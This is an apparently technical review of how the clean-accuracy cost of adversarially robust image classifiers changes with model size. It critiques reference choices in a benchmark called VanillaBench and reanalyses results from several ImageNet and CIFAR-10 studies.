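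One of the 30 ImageNet models is an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. It is at the bottom of the list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, below 29 defended models. The mean clean accuracy in Bunzel's table, 73.12%, can be reproduced only by counting this ResNet-50 as a robust model. Leaving it out raises the average accuracy loss from 17.9 to 18.0 points relative to the best standard model, and from 8.5 to 8.8 points relative to a standard model of the same architecture.

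The mistake also explains one of only two cases in which Bunzel found a robust model more accurate than its same-architecture reference. The model counted as robust in that case was the undefended ResNet-50, which beat the ResNet-50 reference by 0.39 points. Two measurements of ordinary networks can easily differ by that much. The example command in the RobustBench software tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points.

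Some captions in the paper conflict with its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model has more than 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the table is 87.5%. The tables are the safer source because the yearly CIFAR-10 averages for 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2024 can be reproduced from the leaderboard's entries.

### One reference for every robust model

The best, median and top-ten references are each a single number per dataset, so *S* is the same for small and large robust models. This matters for any claim about size, because the accuracy cost then falls by exactly as many points as the robust model's clean accuracy rises.

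Rebuffi and colleagues' 2021 entries on RobustBench make a convenient example, because four of them used the same million synthetic images:

| Network, smallest first | Clean accuracy | Cost against the best standard model (99.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.5% | 16.0 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.3% | 12.2 points |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.5% | 11.0 points |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.5% | 11.0 points |

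Any other fixed reference would raise or lower all four accuracy costs together and leave the trend unchanged. The table therefore shows that larger robust networks were more accurate, up to a point. It cannot show whether robust training reduced their accuracy less, because standard networks may also have improved over the same range of sizes.

Another weakness of the median is that it depends on which models people happened to submit. The ImageNet list has 105 entries with accuracies from 38.1% to 91.0%, and those at the bottom include models that were given only a few examples of each class. Removing them would raise the median, and so increase the accuracy cost calculated for every robust model. The CIFAR lists have only 20 to 22 entries each after the site's curators trimmed them, so a few additions could move their medians too.

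Bunzel also calculated the best, median and top-ten references after excluding models that used extra training data, which should have given a fairer comparison for robust models trained only on the standard images. But the filter, which relies on a label in Papers with Code, did not work for the best models. On all four tests, the best accuracy "without extra data" is the same as the best accuracy overall. On ImageNet, that is the 91.0% achieved by CoCa, an image-text foundation model trained on enormous collections of outside images. The ImageNet top-ten median does not change either. So the 17.9 points include the benefit of outside data with or without the filter.

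### How a borrowed reference creates a trend

If each robust model is compared with a standard model of the same architecture, the reference accuracy can rise with model size, as it should. But this requires a published standard accuracy for every architecture, and often there isn't one. Of the 184 robust models that Bunzel matched by architecture, 94 have a reference taken from a related network.

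The most important case is WideResNet-70-16, which has about 266 million parameters and appears in many of the leading entries. Bunzel found no published CIFAR-10 accuracy for a standard version and instead used the 95.34% of WideResNet-40-8, a network less than a seventh of the size. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) gives WideResNet-40-8 35.7 million parameters, slightly fewer than the 36.5 million of WideResNet-28-10. Bunzel's reference accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 is 96.0%, so the larger robust network is compared with a lower standard accuracy than the smaller one.

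The effect is visible in two pairs of robust networks that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, whose accuracies are on RobustBench:

| | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10**, robust model's clean accuracy | 92.44% | 93.25% |
| Bunzel's reference | 96.0% | 95.34% |
| Cost | 3.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Cost if both references are 96.0% | 3.6 points | 2.8 points |
| **CIFAR-100**, robust model's clean accuracy | 72.58% | 75.22% |
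| Bunzel's reference | 80.75% | 95.34% |
| Cost | 8.2 points | 20.1 points |
| Cost if both references are 80.75% | 8.2 points | 5.5 points |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy cost appears to fall by 1.5 points as the network grows. Nearly half of that fall comes from the lower standard accuracy used as the reference at the larger size. The rest comes from the larger robust network's higher accuracy, though that network was also trained on more synthetic images (50 million, against 20 million for the smaller one). If a standard WideResNet-70-16 could reach 96.81%, the accuracy cost would not have fallen.

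It is hard to guess from the published figures whether it could. In Zagoruyko and Komodakis' experiments, a wider version of WideResNet-28-10 with 52.5 million parameters made slightly more errors on CIFAR-10 than the original, and WideResNet-40-8 did worse than a network half its size, so larger networks were not always more accurate with the training methods of 2016. Their table of network widths also lists WideResNet-28-10 at 95.83%. The 96.0% therefore probably comes from separate runs with different image preprocessing, and the two references are not quite comparable.

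The CIFAR-100 figures contain an error. Zagoruyko and Komodakis report no CIFAR-100 result for WideResNet-40-8, and Bunzel seems to have used its CIFAR-10 accuracy instead. Bunzel states that a robust WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 20.21 points below its reference, which puts the reference at 95.34%. With Bunzel's references, the accuracy cost on CIFAR-100 more than doubles with size, but it falls by about a third if the reference is 80.75% for both networks.

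So the same substitute makes the cost shrink too fast on one dataset and grow on another. The average cost on CIFAR-100 is also too high. It falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points when Bunzel counts only robust models whose exact architecture has a published standard accuracy. On both CIFAR-10 tests, this restriction slightly raises the cost, from 7.6 to 7.9 points and from 3.5 to 4.0, although the abstract describes it as narrowing the gap in general. The ImageNet cost doesn't change, because all the references there were already exact matches.

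The second robust model to beat its standard reference was also compared with a different architecture. This WideResNet-70-16, trained for the Euclidean budget, reached 95.74%, 0.40 points more than the standard WideResNet-40-8. Since the ResNet-50 case has also been explained, VanillaBench contains no example of a robust model outperforming a standard model of its own architecture.

The smallest same-architecture accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 0.11 points, is misleading for another reason. It compares a three-network system, in which one network mixes the outputs of a ResNet-152 and a WideResNet-70-16, with a single network, again the WideResNet-40-8.

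### Years are not sizes

VanillaBench also groups the robust models by year of publication. Since networks have tended to grow, it is tempting to read the yearly averages as a trend with size. These are the figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the last two columns calculated from the first two:

| Year | Robust models, mean clean accuracy | Best standard model so far | Cost | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
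| 2018 | 87.14% | 93.57% | 6.4 points | 2.0 |
| 2019 | 86.99% | 99.37% | 12.4 points | 20.7 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | 99.50% | 14.9 points | 30.9 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | 99.50% | 11.1 points | 23.2 |
| 2022 | 87.50% | 99.50% | 12.0 points | 25.0 |
| 2023 | 93.16% | 99.50% | 6.3 points | 13.7 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | 99.50% | 8.1 points | 17.2 |

Between 2018 and 2023, the robust models' error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.8%, while the reference's fell from 6.4% to 0.5%. The gap between them hardly changed in percentage points, but the ratio of robust to reference error rose from 2.0 to 13.7.

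However, the 2018 reference of 93.57% is too low. It matches the accuracy of a 110-layer ResNet that Zagoruyko and Komodakis list as an older baseline for their network, while Bunzel's own reference for WideResNet-28-10, which dates from 2016, is 96.0%. The trimmed list evidently lacks the better early results. Replacing 93.57% with 96.0% raises the 2018 accuracy cost to 8.9 points, so the trend falls from 8.9 to 6.3 instead of staying flat. The error ratio still rises, but it starts from 3.2. Another possible reference is the standard version that Mądry and colleagues trained of their 2018 robust model. Its accuracy was 95.2%, which puts the 2018 cost at 8.1 points.

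None of this is evidence about size. The 2018 average comes from a single model, a WideResNet-34-10. The 2023 average comes from four models, two of which are WideResNet-28-10s, with the same width as the 2018 model and fewer layers. One of these two smaller models has the highest clean accuracy of the four, 93.69%, but also the lowest robust accuracy. RobustBench lists all four as trained with 10 to 50 million synthetic images each, which the 2018 model did not have.

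The other years are just as mixed. The 2020 average covers 25 models. One is a five-layer network with 44.7% clean accuracy, designed so that its robustness could be proved mathematically. Without it, the average would be 86.2% instead of 84.6%. Three others lost little clean accuracy but are barely robust, with robust accuracies below 2%. In 2024, the seven entries that relied on synthetic images average 93.7% clean accuracy, and the three that did not average 86.0%. Those three account for the apparent increase from 2023 to 2024 in the accuracy lost to robustness.

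On ImageNet, the accuracy lost to robustness fell from 25.0 points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024, and the error ratio fell from 3.0 to 2.5. This looks more promising because the two measures agree. But the only 2019 model is a ResNet-50, and most of the six 2024 models use much newer architectures, so size changed along with architecture and training methods.

### Same architecture, different training

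Comparisons can be far off even when the architectures match exactly. FFiot's *Train CIFAR10 with PyTorch*, a copy of the code project that Bunzel used for small CIFAR-10 networks, lists 93.02% accuracy for ResNet-18 and 95.11% for PreActResNet-18. The two networks differ mainly in the order of operations inside each block. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that the same change of order made a difference of only 0.06 points in 110-layer networks, so most of the 2.1-point gap here probably comes from training. A robust ResNet-18 is compared with the lower figure, so it appears to lose less accuracy. In an earlier version of VanillaBench, a mistaken reference made one robust ResNet-18 appear 21 points more accurate than its standard counterpart.

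The accuracy gap for WideResNet-28-10 also depends on which standard model is used. Bunzel reports 96.0% for a standard model with this architecture, while the only standard CIFAR-10 model that RobustBench lists, also a WideResNet-28-10, scores 94.78%. Wang and colleagues' robust version is 3.6 points less accurate than Bunzel's figure and 2.3 points less accurate than RobustBench's.

On ImageNet, Bunzel chose the original published weights from torchvision, a standard software library, over newer weights from an improved training recipe. This makes the reference models reproducible, but the robust models benefit from recent training methods and the standard ones may not. The choice could also distort a trend with size. Old designs such as ResNet-50 have gained a lot from better recipes since their release, while recent designs, which are often larger, came with modern recipes from the start.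 Using the old weights would make smaller networks appear to lose less accuracy to robustness than they do, which would hide part of any real decline in that loss as models grow.

The most extreme mismatches are in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022), which lists standard counterparts for many RobustBench architectures. On CIFAR-100, its standard WideResNet-70-16 reaches only 60.56% accuracy. Three robust versions of the network score 60.86%, 63.56% and 69.15%, so robust training seems to have raised accuracy by up to 8.6 points. But the table also lists standard WideResNet-34-10s at about 79%, and two standard WideResNet-28-10s at 79.16% and 61.46%. Networks with the same name should not differ by 18 points. Most likely, the training settings did not suit some versions of the code, and the standard WideResNet-70-16 was trained badly. Anyone who used this table to study size could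 wrongly conclude that the accuracy cost disappears in the largest network.

Training data can matter as much as the training method. Gowal and colleagues' 2020 entries on RobustBench include two robust WideResNet-70-16s, one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, with 85.29% clean accuracy, and one trained with extra images, with 91.10%. The extra images reduced the gap to the same 95.34% reference from 10.1 points to 4.2. Model size made much less difference among these entries. Without extra data, the WideResNet-70-16 was slightly less accurate than a WideResNet-34-20, and with extra data it was only 1.6 points more accurate than a WideResNet-28-10.

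Not all of that 5.8-point improvement should be attributed to a smaller accuracy loss from robustness, because the reference network was trained without the extra images, which might have made it more accurate too. Croce and colleagues mark leaderboard entries that use extra data because it gives a clear advantage, but they don't mark entries that added only synthetic images, even 300 million of them. Those are described in a separate note. A researcher who filters the leaderboard by the mark alone will still be mixing models trained on very different amounts of data.

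### What a fair reference needs

Apart from the robust training, the standard model should differ from the robust one as little as possible, so that the comparison shows how that training affects accuracy. Both models need the same architecture, including any small modifications, and the same training images, including synthetic images and any used for pretraining. The same people should train and test both models, so that differences in code and choice of test images don't affect the comparison.

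Tuning is harder to match. Using identical settings is not necessarily fair, because a learning rate or schedule that suits adversarial training may suit ordinary training badly. The two models should instead get equal tuning effort. If a team tries 20 settings for the robust model and reports the best, it should do the same for the standard one. A study of how the accuracy cost changes with size has to do this for every network in the series. If the standard model's accuracy is one point too low at every size, the whole cost curve shifts down, but if it is too low only for the largest network, the measured cost shows a false decline at that size.

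Bunzel recognises most of this and proposes training standard versions of WideResNet-70-16 and similar networks, then testing all the models under one protocol. Until this is done, VanillaBench is good evidence that published robust models are less accurate than standard ones by several points or more, but it does not reliably show whether the difference depends on model size.

### The case for the best available model

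A matched reference is useful for answering a researcher's question. Bunzel is more concerned with organisations deciding whether to use a robust model, and argues that they need to know how much accuracy they would lose. A loss of 2 points may be acceptable in exchange for protection against attacks, while a loss of 10 may make the product unusable.

Without the robust model, such an organisation would use the most accurate standard model it could get, pretrained on outside data if that helped. It would never deploy a standard WideResNet-70-16, so it has no reason to care how one would perform. To this organisation, the 9.4 ImageNet points lost through architecture and data matter as much as the 8.5 lost through robust training. For the ten most robust ImageNet models in VanillaBench, the average loss against the best standard model is still 13.1 points.

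The best model on a leaderboard may not be usable, though. CoCa is far too large for many uses, and a company that has to run its classifier on a phone should use the best standard model that fits there as its reference. The reference will then vary between organisations, but it is fixed for each one, because the organisation gives up the same standard model whether it adopts a small robust model or a large one. The accuracy it loses therefore shrinks whenever the larger robust model is more accurate on ordinary pictures than the smaller one, even if standard networks of the same two sizes would have improved by just as much.

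## What happens to the cost when only the model is made larger?

The simplest way to test the effect of size is to build one kind of network in several sizes and train each size twice on the same data, once normally and once adversarially. Each robust model can then be compared with a standard model of the same kind and size. Three ImageNet studies and one that used CIFAR-10 and MNIST come close to this design. Two more studies enlarge only the robust model, but they repeat each training run, which helps in judging how much the other results could vary by chance.

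### Why size might matter more under attack

Mądry and colleagues gave a geometric reason to expect the cost to fall in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Two classes of pictures can be drawn as two groups of points on a sheet of paper, separated by a straight line. An ordinary classifier only needs to keep each point on the correct side of the line. A robust classifier must do this for a whole box around each point, because an attacker can move the point anywhere inside the box. Where boxes overlap the straight line, the boundary has to bend around them. A small network may be able to represent the straight line but not the bent one. If so, extra size should keep helping the robust model after it stops helping the standard one.

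One experiment on MNIST started with a tiny network and repeatedly doubled its size. The network began with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units. Some of the smallest networks lost nearly all their accuracy when trained to be robust, because they gave every digit the same label. After four doublings, the network had 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units. At that size, the standard network was 99.2% accurate and the robust one 98.8%. The accuracy cost was 0.4 points, the relative cost 0.4%, the error ratio 1.5 and the log-odds gap 0.41.

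This supports the geometric argument for very small networks. It is less informative about larger ones, because a network with 98.8% clean accuracy can have lost at most 1.2 points of accuracy to robustness.

### A change too small to measure

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported that training on adversarial images reduced ImageNet accuracy less for a larger network. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier developed at Google, with and without adversarial images, then did the same with a deeper version with two extra blocks of layers.

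| | Inception v3 | Deeper version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, clean accuracy | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| Robust model, clean accuracy | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| Clean-accuracy cost | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Relative cost | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Error ratio | 1.037 | 1.028 |
| Log-odds gap | 0.047 | 0.035 |

All four measures are lower for the deeper network, but the cost fell by only 0.2 points. A change in cost depends on four measured accuracies, each with its own sampling error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the change is

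$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}$$

where the $p_i$ are the four accuracies and *n* is the number of test pictures. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.18 points, and the change in cost has one of about 0.37. The observed change is roughly half of that. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 680,000 pictures.

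This calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because all four networks classified the same pictures. Pictures that every network gets right, or every network gets wrong, don't add to the uncertainty. Someone with the results for each picture could compute the change in cost for each one and estimate the standard error from the spread of those values. If the change were +1 or −1 on a fifth of the pictures and zero on the rest, the standard error would be about 0.2 points, which is still as large as the effect.

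Rounding alone could also explain the difference. Each accuracy is given to one decimal place, so the true change could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4 points. Training length mattered at least as much as depth. For the original Inception v3, the accuracy cost was 0.5 points after 90,000 training steps and 0.9 after 140,000.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only slightly, partly because the defence was weak. Kurakin and colleagues trained against an attack that takes a single step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Half of each training batch consisted of ordinary pictures, and the adversarial ones carried only about 23% of the total weight in the loss. At a budget of 4/255, this training raised Inception v3's accuracy under the single-step attack from 27.2% to 74.0%, but under a version that takes several steps, it raised accuracy only from 5.5% to 7.5%.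 The 0.8-point drop therefore came with almost no protection from a competent attacker, and the experiment provides little evidence of how much accuracy a network of either size would lose in becoming truly robust.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" varied the width of Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number of filters, and trained each version with and without adversarial training. Comparing the two models' accuracy on ordinary images could have given the cost at each width. However, the paper plots each model's accuracy on adversarial images divided by its own accuracy on ordinary ones, which is closer to a measure of how much accuracy the model loses under attack. In adversarially trained networks, this ratio rose with width and approached 1 under single-step attacks. Under multi-step attacks it mostly rose too, but stayed well below 1.

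### Adding layers on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained against a much stronger attack. In their depth experiment, they increased the network from 152 layers (ResNet-152) to 638 (ResNet-638) and trained only on adversarial images. They made these images with 30 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet. The attack had to make the network choose a particular wrong class, picked at random, which is harder than causing just any mistake.

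The robust network's clean accuracy rose with each increase in depth, from 62.1% with 152 layers to 63.5% with 200, 65.4% with 338, 66.7% with 518 and 67.2% with 638. These figures come from the paper's table of results. The text instead gives 68.7% for the deepest network, a gain of 6.1 points rather than 5.1. The table is probably more reliable, because it covers every depth and agrees with the text on how much robust accuracy improved.

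The standard ResNet-152 was 78.9% accurate, and increasing the depth to 338 layers added only 0.5 points. Xie and Yuille describe standard accuracy as saturated beyond 200 layers. The last column below is therefore based on the assumption that the standard ResNet-638 was no more accurate than the standard ResNet-338.

| | ResNet-152 | ResNet-338 | ResNet-638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, clean accuracy | 78.9% | 79.4% | 79.4% (assumed) |
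| Robust model, clean accuracy | 62.1% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Robust model, accuracy under 2,000-step PGD | 42.2% | 44.6% | 46.7% |
| Clean-accuracy cost | 16.8 points | 14.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Relative cost | 21.3% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| Error ratio | 1.80 | 1.68 | 1.59 |
| Log-odds gap | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

All four measures fall. Between ResNet-152 and ResNet-338, where no assumption is needed, the cost fell by 2.8 points, about seven times the standard error from sampling. The error ratio fell by about four and a half times its standard error. The assumption about ResNet-638 doesn't have to be exact. The error ratio would still be lower than at 152 layers unless the standard ResNet-638 had an accuracy of at least 81.7%. That would be a gain of 2.8 points over ResNet-152, whereas more than doubling the depth to 338 layers gained only 0.5.

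Robust accuracy rose along with clean accuracy, so the deeper networks did not gain clean accuracy by giving up robustness. Training against a weaker attack can produce that trade-off. When Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 with 5 attack steps instead of 30, its clean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.9%, almost as much as it gained from quadrupling the depth, but its robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 37.8%. ResNet-638 had about the same clean accuracy as the ResNet-152 trained with 5 steps, and its robust accuracy was 8.9 points higher.

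Xie and Yuille's experiments also help explain why Kurakin and colleagues found such a small loss of clean accuracy, because they show that a model can lose little accuracy and still seem robust if it is tested only against weak attacks. When they trained ResNet-152 on equal numbers of ordinary pictures and adversarial pictures made with the 5-step attack, it reached 78.6% clean accuracy, only 0.3 points below the standard model. It classified 41.5% of pictures correctly under a 10-step attack but none under a 2,000-step attack.

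### Four sizes and fourteen budgets

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) published the most complete set of clean accuracies in an appendix to *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, a study of whether robust networks make better starting points for learning new tasks. They trained networks of several sizes, with and without adversarial training, and listed the clean accuracy of each.

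Both kinds of network trained for 90 passes through the data, with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. The only difference was that the robust networks learned from pictures altered by a three-step attack. Each network size was trained with nine limits on the overall (Euclidean) magnitude of the change, and three of the four sizes were also trained with five limits on the change to each pixel value. WideResNet-50-2 and WideResNet-50-4 are versions of ResNet-50 that are two and four times as wide.

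These are the costs in points, calculated from their accuracies for half of the fourteen budgets:

| Budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | WideResNet-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Euclidean 0.5 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Euclidean 1 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Euclidean 3 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| Euclidean 5 | 24.2 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
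| Per pixel 4/255 | 17.3 | 11.9 | 8.6 | – |
| Per pixel 8/255 | 27.7 | 21.3 | 16.2 | – |

(A Euclidean budget of 3, spread evenly over one of these pictures, would change each pixel value by about 2/255.)

For Euclidean budgets of 0.5 or more, and for all five per-pixel budgets, the cost fell with each of the 22 increases in network size. These falls are not independent, because every cost for a given network is calculated from the same standard accuracy. If the standard ResNet-50's accuracy happened to be half a point too low, all of that network's costs would be half a point too small. But an error of that size could not produce falls of several points.

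The other measures agree in most cases. At a Euclidean budget of 3, the figures are:

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | WideResNet-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, clean accuracy | 69.8% | 75.8% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| Robust model, clean accuracy | 53.1% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| Relative cost | 23.9% | 17.1% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| Error ratio | 1.55 | 1.54 | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| Log-odds gap | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

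From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the cost fell by 3.7 points, but the error ratio hardly changed. Errors fell both with and without robust training, and robust training still multiplied them by about the same factor. At a budget of 5, the ratio rose slightly, from 1.80 to 1.81. It clearly fell only with the wider networks. At a budget of 3, its fall from ResNet-50 to WideResNet-50-4 is more than seven times the standard error, so over that part of the range, the cost shrinks whether it is measured in points or as an error ratio.

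The budget also affects how much size seems to help. Between the smallest and largest networks, the accuracy cost fell by 5.1 points at a budget of 1 and by 11.5 points at a budget of 5, but the proportional fall was greater at the smaller budget, at about two-thirds compared with about half. WideResNet-50-4 lost about as much accuracy at a budget of 5 as ResNet-50 did at a budget of 3, so the extra width allowed protection against larger changes at a similar accuracy cost.

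At the smallest budgets, some robust networks were more accurate than the standard ones. WideResNet-50-2 was 0.2 to 0.3 points more accurate with robust training at budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. This is weak evidence that the cost had disappeared, because the sampling error of a single cost is also about 0.3 points and all three comparisons use the same standard network, which may have scored low by chance. A budget of 0.05 also offers very little protection. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, would change each pixel value by about a thirtieth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

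"Larger" has to mean larger within a family of networks. Salman and colleagues trained six other architectures at a budget of 3. One of them, VGG-16, has more than ten times as many parameters as ResNet-18, yet it lost slightly more accuracy when made robust, 16.9 points against 16.7. DenseNet-161, which is much smaller than VGG-16, lost 11.3 points. A plot of the drop in accuracy against parameter count for all ten networks would therefore reflect differences in design as well as size.

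The study's main weakness for this purpose is that its appendix lists only clean accuracies. All the robust networks with the same budget were trained against the same attack, but they may not have become equally robust. The wider networks may have lost less clean accuracy partly because they were less robust, and experiments on CIFAR-10 make this possibility harder to dismiss.

### Diminishing returns on CIFAR-10

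Wu and colleagues trained a 34-layer WideResNet at three widths and repeated each run three times. They did not train standard versions, so their results give no costs, but the algebra still helps:

$$\text{change in cost}=(S_2-S_1)-(C_2-C_1)$$

If the larger standard network is at least as accurate as the smaller one, the cost can fall by at most the increase in the robust network's clean accuracy.

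With the TRADES trade-off weight at 6, clean accuracy was 76.3% at width 1, 84.4% at width 5 and 84.9% at width 10. Going from width 1 to 5 could therefore have reduced the accuracy cost by as much as 8.2 points, but going from 5 to 10 could have reduced it by at most 0.5, even though that step roughly quadrupled the number of parameters. Robust accuracy under PGD also rose at first, from 47.8% to 54.5%, and then barely changed, at 54.2%.

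Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy cost fell from 13.3 points to 7.9 when they made their CIFAR-10 network ten times as wide. They tested only two widths, so they could not tell where in that range the drop happened. Judging by Wu and colleagues' results, most of it probably came before the network reached half the larger width.

Huang, Lu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, started where Wu and colleagues stopped. They used TRADES on four WideResNets, with three runs each. The spreads are standard deviations between runs:

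| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 84.62% ± 0.06 | 51.66% ± 0.29 |
| WideResNet-34-12 | 66.5 million | 84.93% ± 0.24 | 51.97% ± 0.09 |
| WideResNet-46-14 | 128 million | 85.22% ± 0.15 | 52.63% ± 0.18 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 85.51% ± 0.24 | 52.80% ± 0.14 |

Making the network seven times as large raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points. With Bunzel's figure of 96.0% for a standard WideResNet-28-10 as a rough baseline, the cost would have fallen from 11.4 points to 10.5 if standard accuracy had not improved with size. But if the standard WideResNet-70-16 reached 96.3%, the error ratio would have risen. Whether the error ratio rose or fell therefore depends on a few tenths of a point of standard accuracy, which this study did not measure. On CIFAR-100, the same increase in size raised clean accuracy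 by 0.6 points, no more than the spread between runs of the largest network.

Size helped more when Huang and colleagues used a better design. They trained more than 1,200 networks and found that adding layers or width did not reliably improve robustness, because the effect depended on where in the network they were added. Their redesigned network with 19 million parameters matched the clean accuracy of the 267-million-parameter WideResNet and was 1.6 points more robust. Enlarging the redesigned network from 19 to 147 million parameters raised its clean accuracy by 1.6 points, nearly twice the gain from enlarging the WideResNet. The flat results above may therefore be due to the standard way of scaling WideResNets rather than to size in general.

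### The same settings can give different protection

Robust accuracy stopped improving with width because wider networks' predictions are less stable under attack at the same trade-off weight. Wu and colleagues attribute this instability to how steeply a network's loss can change when its input changes. For a simplified type of network that stays close to its initial weights during training, they proved that this steepness is at most proportional to $\sqrt{mH}$, where *m* is the width and *H* is the depth. This upper limit doesn't prove that the steepness itself grows with width, but when they estimated it during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it was generally greater in wider networks.

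Wider networks needed a larger trade-off weight to reach their highest robust accuracy, which came at a weight of 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10. Going from width 5 to width 10 raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points, from 81.6% to 82.2%, when each network used its own best weight, and by 2.0 points when both used a weight of 12.

"The same recipe" can mean identical settings, which most studies use, or equal effort to find good settings for each size. Identical settings may make a larger network more accurate but less stable, which makes its accuracy cost look smaller. This effect cannot explain all of Xie and Yuille's result, because their deeper networks were more accurate on both ordinary and adversarial pictures. It could explain some of the fall in cost in Salman and colleagues' networks.

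### Robust overfitting and the amount of data

Adversarial training can also lead to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new pictures peaks partway through training and then declines. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported this in 2020. Wu and colleagues saw the same decline on CIFAR-10 and found that it came mainly from the network's predictions becoming less stable under attack as training went on, rather than from changes in clean accuracy.

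The result therefore depends on when training stops. A network trained past its most robust point may lose robustness while its clean accuracy holds steady or even rises. A larger network can fit the training images faster, so after the same number of passes through the data, it could be further past its peak than a smaller one. To account for this, Wu and colleagues plotted accuracy against width using each network at its highest robust accuracy. In the repeated runs, they reduced the learning rate quickly near the end of training to limit overfitting.

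Overfitting may also explain why size kept helping on ImageNet but soon stopped helping on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. Xie and Yuille thought that even ResNet-152 was too small to fit the adversarial images they trained it on, so a deeper network should help. A WideResNet can fit the CIFAR-10 training set closely, but it needs more examples. The leaderboard entries by Gowal and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since their largest network beat a smaller one only when it had extra images. However, the two datasets differ in more than the number of images, and none of these studies varied both network size and the amount of data to separate their effects.

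### How much the results could vary by chance

The standard errors given so far account only for the choice of test pictures. Training results also vary, because networks start from random weights and see the data in random order. Researchers measure this variation by repeating the training with different random seeds. If σ is the standard deviation in accuracy between runs and each of the four models is trained *k* times, training adds about 4σ²/*k* to the variance of a change in accuracy cost.

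On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of clean accuracy was between 0.06 and 0.24 points for Huang and colleagues' WideResNets. It was mostly similar for Wu and colleagues' networks, but reached 0.8 points for the widest. ImageNet networks may behave differently, and the ImageNet studies give only a single accuracy for each network. As a rough check, suppose σ is 0.2 points and each network was trained once. The standard error of a change in cost on ImageNet then rises from about 0.4 points to 0.6. If σ is 0.8, it rises to about 1.6.

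| Change in size | Fall in cost | Fall divided by standard error, σ = 0.2 | Fall divided by standard error, σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 to deeper version | 0.2 points | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-152 to ResNet-338 | 2.8 points | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50 to WideResNet-50-4, Euclidean budget 3 | 4.7 points | 8.4 | 2.9 |

Even with the pessimistic value, the widest comparison from Salman and colleagues remains reasonably convincing. The one from Xie and Yuille would be uncertain on its own, but it belongs to a series of five depths in which the robust network's clean accuracy rose with each increase in depth. A steady rise like this is less likely to occur by chance than a difference between two sizes.

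Testing more sizes also shows whether the improvement is slowing down. At a budget of 3, the accuracy cost found by Salman and colleagues fell by 3.7, 2.9 and 1.8 points over three successive increases in model size. Each fall was about a fifth of the cost remaining before it (22%, 22% and 18%). Four sizes are too few to show where the decline ends.

### Newer networks

Robust ImageNet classifiers have improved a great deal since these experiments. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four that trained with a per-pixel budget of 4/255:

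| Robust network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |

The robust Swin-L is more accurate on ordinary images than any standard ResNet that Salman and colleagues trained, the best of which reached 77.9%. The accuracy levels in the older studies are therefore out of date.

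Their finding about size is separate, and these four networks don't test it. The two with about 200 million parameters are the most accurate, but they also have newer designs than the ResNet-101 and trained for longer, with stronger data augmentation (random alterations that make the training pictures more varied). Reznik and colleagues compared the networks with human judgement and didn't need standard versions, so the table gives no accuracy costs. Its accuracies come from 1,000 pictures, so each clean accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A modern repeat of the older experiments would train small and large versions of a network such as Swin with both standard and adversarial training, tuning each equally.

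### Equal size is not equal compute

Each attack step adds compute, so the robust networks in these studies used much more than their standard counterparts. They used up to four times as much with Salman and colleagues' three-step attack and up to 31 times as much with Xie and Yuille's 30-step attack.

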